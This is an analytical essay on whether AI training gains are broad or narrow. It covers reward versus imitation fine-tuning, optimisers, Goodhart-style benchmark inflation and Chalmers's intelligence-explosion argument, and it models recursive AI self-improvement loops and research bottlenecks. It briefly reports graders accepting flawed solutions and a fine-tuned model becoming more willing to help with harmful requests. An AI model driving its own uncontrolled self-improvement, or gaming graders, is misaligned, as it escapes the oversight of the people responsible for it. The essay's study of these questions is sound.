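Reward training also tends to change the rest of the model less, because it strengthens text that the model was already likely to write. When Huan and colleagues asked for an email resigning from a job, the reward-trained model departed from the base model's most likely wording at 14 points. The imitation-trained model did so at 158, often by inserting words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that belong in a long mathematical solution. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) cites research linking the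 loss of old abilities to how far training moves a model's probabilities. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a severe loss in a model that had learned from examples about nutrition. The share of questions not about food that it recognised fell from 99.6 percent to 10.7 percent.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain the difference in terms of strategies. In their mathematical model, rewards strengthen every strategy that works on the training problems, while keeping the base model's preferences among them. Imitation strengthens only the strategies that the teacher happened to use. Either method can worsen performance on a task that needs a strategy the training problems did not reward. In their comparison of solutions to 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after reward training.

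Gains from imitation can also spread well. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noticed that a reward-trained model typically learns from eight attempts at each problem, while the imitation-trained model it is compared with sees one solution. When they matched the number of attempts, imitation improved general reasoning as much as rewards did. The larger set covered more of the rare ways of solving a problem, which also helped on other tasks. But the best results came mostly from imitating solutions that a reward-trained model had written, so reward training still contributed to those gains.

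In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that some earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate 20,480 long mathematics solutions. After one pass through the solutions, transfer was weak and some abilities had declined. After eight passes, scores had risen from 37.5 to 55.1 percent in programming, from 44.1 to 63.3 in science and from 64.2 to 68.9 in instruction-following. The model also became more willing to help with harmful requests.

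The subject of the training may matter less than what a model learns from it. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a student model wrote its own answers to programming or science questions while a teacher model skilled at mathematics guided its choice of words. The student generally improved at mathematics without seeing any mathematics problems.

### Testing whether mathematics training works through the general factor

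If mathematics training worked only by raising the general factor, dividing each test's gain by its loading would give the same number for every test. Haznitrama and colleagues report loadings, based on 156 models, for three of the benchmarks that Cheng, Huang and colleagues used with Qwen. The table shows the change in each score in percentage points, with that change divided by the loading in brackets.

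| Test | Loading | After rewards | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 0.943 | +4.9 (5.2) | +13.7 (14.5) |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 0.926 | +5.9 (6.4) | −10.6 (−11.4) |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 0.870 | +11.2 (12.9) | +34.7 (39.9) |

Strictly, gains should be measured in standard deviations for this test, because a given rise in the general factor should move a score further on a benchmark where models differ more. The reward-trained model would pass only if the 156 models' scores were about 2.5 times as spread out in mathematics as in science, and twice as spread out in mathematics as in programming, which is possible. The imitation-trained model fails whatever the spread, because all three loadings are positive, so a rise in the general factor cannot lower the programming score while raising the other two.

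The model trained with rewards also fails if instruction-following counts. Its IFEval score fell by 6.6 points, although a similar benchmark, IFBench, has a loading of 0.861. This failure is less certain than that of the imitation-trained model, because Huan and colleagues found a slight rise on IFEval after similar reward training, while programming scores fell after imitation training in both studies. Rewards for mathematics still improved scores on 12 of the 18 benchmarks, so the gains were fairly broad.

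### Better learning algorithms

An optimiser is the rule that turns the measured slope of the loss into a change in each parameter. It takes no account of what the text is about, so a better one can speed up learning in every subject. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each parameter's average recent slope by the slope's typical size. If one parameter has a steady slope of 0.1 and another of 0.001, plain gradient descent moves the first a hundred times as far, while Adam moves both about equally.

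Switching from gradient descent, the simplest training rule, to Adam helps a language model most with rare words. Frederik Kunstner and others showed in 2024 that gradient descent learns rare words much more slowly than common ones, and that Adam largely avoids this problem. This uneven improvement tends to reach many subjects, because specialised subjects use many words that seldom occur elsewhere.

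Researchers can compare architectures in the same way if they keep the training text fixed. In 2024 Roger Waleffe and others at the chip company Nvidia trained models with 8 billion parameters to compare the transformer with Mamba, a design that compresses what it has read into a running summary. Mamba matched the transformer on many tasks but did worse when it had to copy something exactly, such as a number from a phone book. A hybrid of the two beat the transformer on all twelve standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 points.

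Many algorithmic gains shrink or disappear when the setting changes. Sharan Narang and others at Google retested many published modifications of the transformer in 2021 and found that most made no meaningful difference. Kaiyue Wen and others at Stanford compared ten carefully tuned optimisers in 2025 and found that the best were about 1.4 times as fast as a version of Adam in models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Other gains grow, and Hans Gundlach and others found in 2025 that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design, increases with computation. A developer who tests an idea only on small models could therefore adopt one that stops helping in larger models, or reject one that would have become valuable.

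These comparisons mostly measure loss or an average score, so there is less evidence about how broadly gains spread from algorithms than from post-training. The case that algorithmic gains spread broadly rests mainly on how algorithms work. The same optimiser can train a network on any text, and Cheng, Hao and colleagues used one reward algorithm for all six fields, though they still had to supply suitable problems for each.

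### Whether each skill needs its own problems

That need is the basis of an argument against a rapid, broad intelligence explosion. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Nobody becomes good at most tasks without practising them.
2. For most tasks, AI companies have text about the work but no record of people doing it. Programming is an exception, because the code is the work.
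3. A more efficient learner does not help where the relevant data do not exist.
4. Simulations cannot fill the gap. Developers have no way to check them against reality, and some information, such as what customers will prefer, does not exist until a market produces it.
5. So superintelligence in most fields has to wait until AI systems work throughout the economy and collect experience there.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed expects an isolated laboratory to keep raising its test scores while real ability falls behind. According to the essay, project maintainers would reject almost half of the programming solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular benchmark. The essay also cites a company that builds training environments for AI developers, where one engineer spends about a week on each environment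 to correct a single observed weakness. Abilities that used to emerge together with greater scale now seem to need separate work.

The first step is too strong. Ren and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on solutions to Countdown, a toy game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Its science score rose from 44.1 to 53.0 percent, programming from 37.5 to 43.8 and AIME from 14.7 to 41.7. The researchers think the model had learned habits such as checking its work and going back after a mistake. Such habits can help a model with unfamiliar tasks, but they cannot supply facts it has never encountered. However, an older model with 20 billion parameters barely improved at mathematics after the same training.

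The results for logic puzzles support Reed's claim that skills need practice, but not the claim that practice material has to arrive slowly. Cheng, Hao and colleagues generated the zebra puzzles with one program and could check the answers with another. The chess program AlphaZero became stronger than any human by playing only against itself. Wherever a computer can both set problems and check solutions, a developer can produce practice as fast as the hardware allows, even for a skill that transfers poorly. The argument therefore depends most on the fourth step. That step is convincing for running a restaurant or choosing a drone design for a particular war, where results have to be judged outside the computer. It is much weaker for mathematics, a good deal of programming, and engineering problems for which accurate simulators exist.

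Another way around the shortage would be a system that learns quickly on the job. Reed replies that researchers in an isolated laboratory would need a varied set of real problems to tell which learning method was best. But the researchers could keep whole fields out of training, including fields whose answers they already have, and measure how fast each method learns them. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) describes a modest experiment of this kind. Models that had practised using a teacher's comments on mathematics became better at using comments on programming, and vice versa.

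Mathematics and programming are closely related, so this is weak evidence about restaurants or drones. But it suggests that the delay in Reed's fifth step depends on how much real experience a good learner needs. A system that could learn drone design from ten crashed prototypes would still have to crash them, but that might take only a few weeks.

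## Whether the explosion argument needs a lever, and who can pull it

An intelligence explosion may not need a lever that raises every ability. For the explosion to continue, each machine only has to be better than its maker at building machines. Its other abilities would determine how the explosion affects everyone else, since a machine that was good only at designing successors could not cure diseases or win wars.

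### Chalmers's argument without general intelligence

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, first states Good's argument in terms of intelligence, then revises it for people who doubt that any single property should be called intelligence. The revised version requires two capacities, G and H. G amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it can create systems with still more. H is a capacity that people care about, such as the ability to do science or make weapons. In his example, G is programming ability and H is some specific reasoning ability.

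In the formal version, G(x) is how much of the capacity a system x has, and G′(x) is the highest level of G that x could give to a system it created. The argument then runs as follows:

1. People can create a system with more G than they have themselves.
2. Among the systems that follow, if one has more G than another, its G′ is higher by at least the same ratio.
3. So G can grow by at least a fixed factor in every generation. If people have a G of 100 and can build a system with 110, that system can build one with at least 121, and so on.
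4. Among those same systems, a large enough increase in G always brings H above any level one cares to name.
5. So G and H will both explode, unless something stops the systems from using their abilities.

Chalmers calls the link in step 2 strict tracking and the much weaker link in step 4 loose tracking. Both have to hold only in systems "downstream from us", meaning the systems that people create, the systems that those create, and so on, with G rising each time. The growth also doesn't have to continue forever. At 10 percent per generation, G rises a hundredfold in 49 generations. If G must rise a thousandfold for H to rise a hundredfold, that takes 73 generations.

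In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Hutter (2012) wrote that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" a proper definition of intelligence. Hutter mostly agrees with the argument, but his summary of it begins with the claim that there is something like intelligence, with which many capacities correlate. Chalmers's rebuilt version had removed that claim by linking G to H directly. Hutter's complaint about the missing definition is fairer, because knowing that G and H will rise is not enough to work out what a society of such machines would be like, and he thinks that requires a definition.

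Step 2 is a version of Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His later paper, also titled *The Singularity*, replies to 26 commentaries. He was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on this thesis, because he thinks the whole argument may depend on it. He also repeats a parody that a teacher put to him at a talk in Berkeley. Suppose that people train a "superteacher" who is better at teaching than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better ones, and a teaching explosion would follow. Chalmers notes that a teacher who is 10 percent better than another does not necessarily have pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and that the limits of the human brain would eventually reduce the gains, so an ability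 that can be applied to itself does not necessarily keep growing.

### Existing systems and the ones designers will make

The difference between a correlation and a lever matters again in step 4. Chalmers describes the link between G and H as a correlation. Benchmark scores show that existing models that are good at programming tend to be good at reasoning too. Step 4 is about future systems that designers will make by deliberately raising G, so these scores may not be evidence for it.

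In Pearl's notation, we can estimate E(H | G high) from the scores, but the argument needs E(H | do(G high)), the average H after someone has raised G. That average may depend on how they raise G, as with total cholesterol.

Suppose that language models have always improved at programming and medicine together, because developers trained each new model with more text and computation. An AI system then generates a million programming exercises and trains its successor on them, which makes the successor better at programming. The successor may be no better at medicine, even though the two abilities correlated perfectly in all earlier models.

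Chalmers anticipates part of this problem. He says it is far from trivial that correlations found in humans will also hold in artificial systems, but replies that they need to hold only in some type of system, such as one family of architectures. Specifying the architecture isn't quite enough, because the correlation in the example failed due to a change in the method of improvement, while the architecture stayed the same. The type would also have to include how designers raise G.

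His other reply is stronger. A system with G does not need to have H itself, as long as it has the capacity to create systems with H. His example is happiness. There is little reason to expect a better designer to be happier, but it may well be better at creating happy systems. Similarly, a machine that knows nothing about medicine might be able to build one that is superb at it. Under this version, nobody has to find a training method that improves programming and medicine together, because the designer can improve medicine as a separate project. However, someone then has to choose to do so, and the argument again depends on transfer, this time between kinds of research instead of kinds of task, because skill at building systems that program better has to carry over to building systems that are better at medicine.

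Chalmers calls the extent of these correlations a substantive open question. He suspects that enough capacities are linked to make any explosion an interesting one, but he offers little evidence for this.

### A loop that needs only research skill

The argument is therefore compatible with intelligence being a bundle of capacities. The loop needs only the ones used in AI research, such as proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. Some recent models of the loop work this way. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) tracks how much improvements in AI raise research productivity, and how long each improvement takes to feed back into research. It describes its measure of capability as local to research, "not a universal scalar measure of intelligence".

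Whether other abilities improve too depends on what the research produces. Suppose that in each cycle, an AI uses its research skill to improve that same skill by 10 percent, and its medical skill improves by some fraction of that percentage. If the fraction is 0.8, medical skill improves by 8 percent per cycle, but if it is 0.02, by only 0.2 percent.

| Cycles | Research skill | Second ability, fraction 0.8 | Second ability, fraction 0.02 |
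|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 259 | 216 | 102 |
| 25 | 1,083 | 685 | 105 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 4,690 | 111 |

With the high fraction, both abilities explode, but with the low one, research skill rises 117-fold while medicine improves by about a tenth. In both cases, if a researcher tested one system from each cycle, research skill and medicine would rank the systems in the same order. The rank correlation would be 1, because it depends only on the order of the scores and not on how much they change. A strong general factor across successive generations of AI is therefore compatible with an explosion in research skill that barely improves medicine.

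Even the low fraction satisfies step 4 of Chalmers's argument, because medicine improving by 0.2 percent per cycle will eventually pass any level. But a hundredfold improvement would take 2,305 cycles. Research skill would have to grow by a factor of about 10⁹⁵ in that time, and some physical limit would surely stop it long before then. Loose tracking is therefore too weak to make the explosion matter, and the fraction would have to be larger.

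That fraction depends on what the researchers find. If they mostly find ways to train larger networks, or better learning algorithms, it will probably be high, since these changes tend to help with many kinds of task. If they mostly give the system more practice in programming, it could be near zero or even negative for some abilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a change to one component does not necessarily improve even a system's general research ability. The fraction may also change from one cycle to the next, so past broad gains would not guarantee later ones.

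A low fraction would not necessarily hold the second ability back permanently. After 50 cycles, research skill in the example is 117 times its starting level. If that means 117 times as much research in each cycle, a developer could divide the work among 100 abilities and still give each one more than the entire original effort. An explosion could therefore happen even if Robin Hanson is right that intelligence has no single place to improve, because a huge workforce of AI researchers would improve the many places separately. Progress would be slower in fields where practice requires real customers, patients or drones, and it would happen only in the fields that somebody chose to work on.

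### Which explosion claims need a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that intelligence is a very large bundle of abilities. They define it as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. They think any weighting of those goals is arbitrary, and human vision is an example of the problem. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing, but it has nothing obvious in common with solving verbal puzzles. A measure of general intelligence that left out vision would ignore a large part of what people's minds do, but including it would require choosing how much weight to give it.

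The example with two abilities shows how much the weights matter. If research skill rises 117-fold and medicine 1.1-fold, their equally weighted average rises 59-fold. If the average instead covers research skill and 99 abilities that each rise 1.1-fold, it rises only 2.3-fold, even though the machines are the same. Either figure for the growth in their intelligence therefore mostly reflects a choice of weights.

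Hutter prefers a measure that averages an agent's expected performance over all possible environments, giving simpler ones more weight, and yields a number between 0 and 1. This doesn't fully avoid the choice, because how simple an environment is depends partly on the language used to describe it. The average also need not have a single cause that a designer could improve.

Hutter also shows that the shape of a growth curve can depend on the scale. Suppose a chess program's strength is *I*, with perfect play at 1. Three successive programs with strengths of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 seem to level off. On the scale 1/(1 − *I*), they score 10, 100 and 1,000, which looks like an explosion. Hutter thinks the first scale is more plausible for chess, but leaves open whether a similar bound would prevent an explosion in the real world, where a tiny advantage might decide who wins.

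Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument therefore defeats claims that intelligence as a whole will grow exponentially, or that a machine will be a thousand times as intelligent as a person, unless their proponents first defend a particular scale for measuring intelligence. It also undermines the first version of Chalmers's argument, in which each generation exceeds the last by at least δ in intelligence.

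Some comparisons of intelligence don't need a single scale. A machine that is better than another at every task scores higher overall under any set of positive weights. Good defined his ultraintelligent machine this way, as one that surpasses people in all intellectual activities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a machine will appear soon, because a system built differently from a brain will probably keep some weaknesses that people lack. They expect something closer to what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls a savant system, which is superhuman in some areas and poor in others. This is a separate prediction about machines and does not follow from the absence of a single scale.

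Claims about particular abilities also survive. A machine that designed weapons better than any person but could not fold a shirt would be dangerous, even though it would have no definite overall intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to Chalmers that human concerns will distort any measure people devise. Chalmers answered that a measure built around human concerns would at least capture something humans care about. This is a good answer for a measure of one such ability, but it gives no reason to trust a growth rate for intelligence as a whole.

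### Research skill as a bundle of its own

The bundle version still assumes that research skill can rise as a whole, and the same doubts apply to it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence makes sense, but disputes the assumption that it will keep growing at an accelerating rate. Two of his objections concern what is supposed to grow.

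As evidence for the proportionality thesis, Chalmers writes that a relatively small difference in design capacity, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, led to the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this example conflates intelligence with design capacity. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they were much less able to design intelligent systems. This counts against the version of the argument that relies on general intelligence and suits the version that relies on G. But Thorstad points out that the example doesn't support the G version either, because it is not obvious that the machines Turing designed could design anything at all. The example shows that a talented designer can build something remarkable, but step 2 requires the thing built to be a better designer.

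His other objection, taken from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, is about bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the last tenth cannot speed up, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. AI research consists of many different tasks, so a machine that is very good at most of them may still have to wait for people to do the rest.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds this into a model of AI research. In the model, AI can do a share α of the tasks, and people do the others. Doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another, to a degree that the model sets with a number σ between 0 and 1. However much computing power the developer has, research output cannot exceed

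human-only output × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

When σ is close to 0, no task can make up for another. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit is then ten times human-only output, as in Thorstad's example. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, the limit is about 370 times human-only output if AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, but only about six times if it can do half. So AI has to master most research tasks, but not all of them, before research speeds up enormously.

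The model also shows why automating more tasks isn't enough. With a fixed number of chips, each newly automated task takes computing power away from the others. Output keeps growing only if AI also becomes more efficient, doing more research with the same chips. The loop therefore needs both automation and efficiency, and neither can replace the other. The model still contains a limited lever, because a single quantity, the level of AI technology, raises both, though Tadepalli assumes this link rather than deriving it. The model covers only the tasks of AI research, not medicine or persuasion.

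### Who supplies the improvements

A lever can drive an explosion only if the systems being improved can use it on their successors. Scale is the lever with the best evidence of broad effects, but using it takes chips, power stations and money, which no AI system can produce by thinking alone. Chalmers counts resource shortages among the "defeaters" that could stop systems from using their abilities, and his conclusion holds only if there are no defeaters. He expects that there will be enough energy for many generations of machines and that they will find better ways to use it.

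AI can help supply scale indirectly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an economic loop in which better AI raises output, and the extra output pays for more computing power and data. This may well keep the growth going, but factories and power lines take time to build. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses the term "generation time" for how long one pass through the loop takes. He shows that capability cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

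An old argument for an explosion in computing speed illustrates his point. If the first doubling of speed takes two years and each doubling halves the time needed for the next, the waits are two years, one year, six months and so on. They add up to four years, so speed would double infinitely many times in that period. But if every new generation of chips takes at least a year to build, speed doubles only three times in those four years, an eightfold increase. That is still very fast growth, and Ord notes that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite.

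AI can more easily improve algorithms and synthetic data (training material that AI systems generate) by itself. A better optimiser may take only a few lines of code, and an AI system can write a million programming problems and check the answers. But testing a new algorithm requires training networks, including large ones, so even research on algorithms uses a lot of computing power.

The levers AI can most easily use by itself are sometimes narrow, since the practice it generates may help little outside mathematics and programming. Better learning algorithms are more promising, because AI can work on them directly and they probably improve a wider range of abilities.

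Researchers disagree about whether such improvements could sustain an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. Hutter called this implausible in 2012, even with better algorithms, but gave little argument. Tadepalli estimates how many times two quantities double when total research effort doubles: the limit that the remaining human-only tasks place on research output, and efficiency. Both numbers must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating. The estimates are 3.45 for the limit and 1.07 for efficiency, but either could plausibly be below 1. Across many simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, an explosion occurred 49 percent of the time. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations.

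These figures are optimistic in one respect, because they count only the computing power that runs AI researchers. A shortage of chips for experiments or for training new models could also slow progress. The figures also extrapolate from recent progress, most of which came while the supply of chips was growing quickly.

AI also doesn't have to pull any of these levers alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres can together form the loop of recursive improvement, so it doesn't require one AI that rewrites its own code. At present they do form such a loop, and AI's share of the work is very uneven.

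OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's research. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of the assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the increase does not measure ability alone.

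The differences between kinds of task are as large as the gains over time. From August to mid-October, the agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. Such a gap would be surprising if research skill were a single quantity, although the tasks may also differ in difficulty. The low success rate at writing this code matters for the loop because better code lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which is part of the efficiency that Tadepalli found to be the likelier bottleneck.

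OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or 40 percent of its staff. The researchers evidently value the agents highly, but they also value the remaining computing power and staff, which the agents cannot yet replace.
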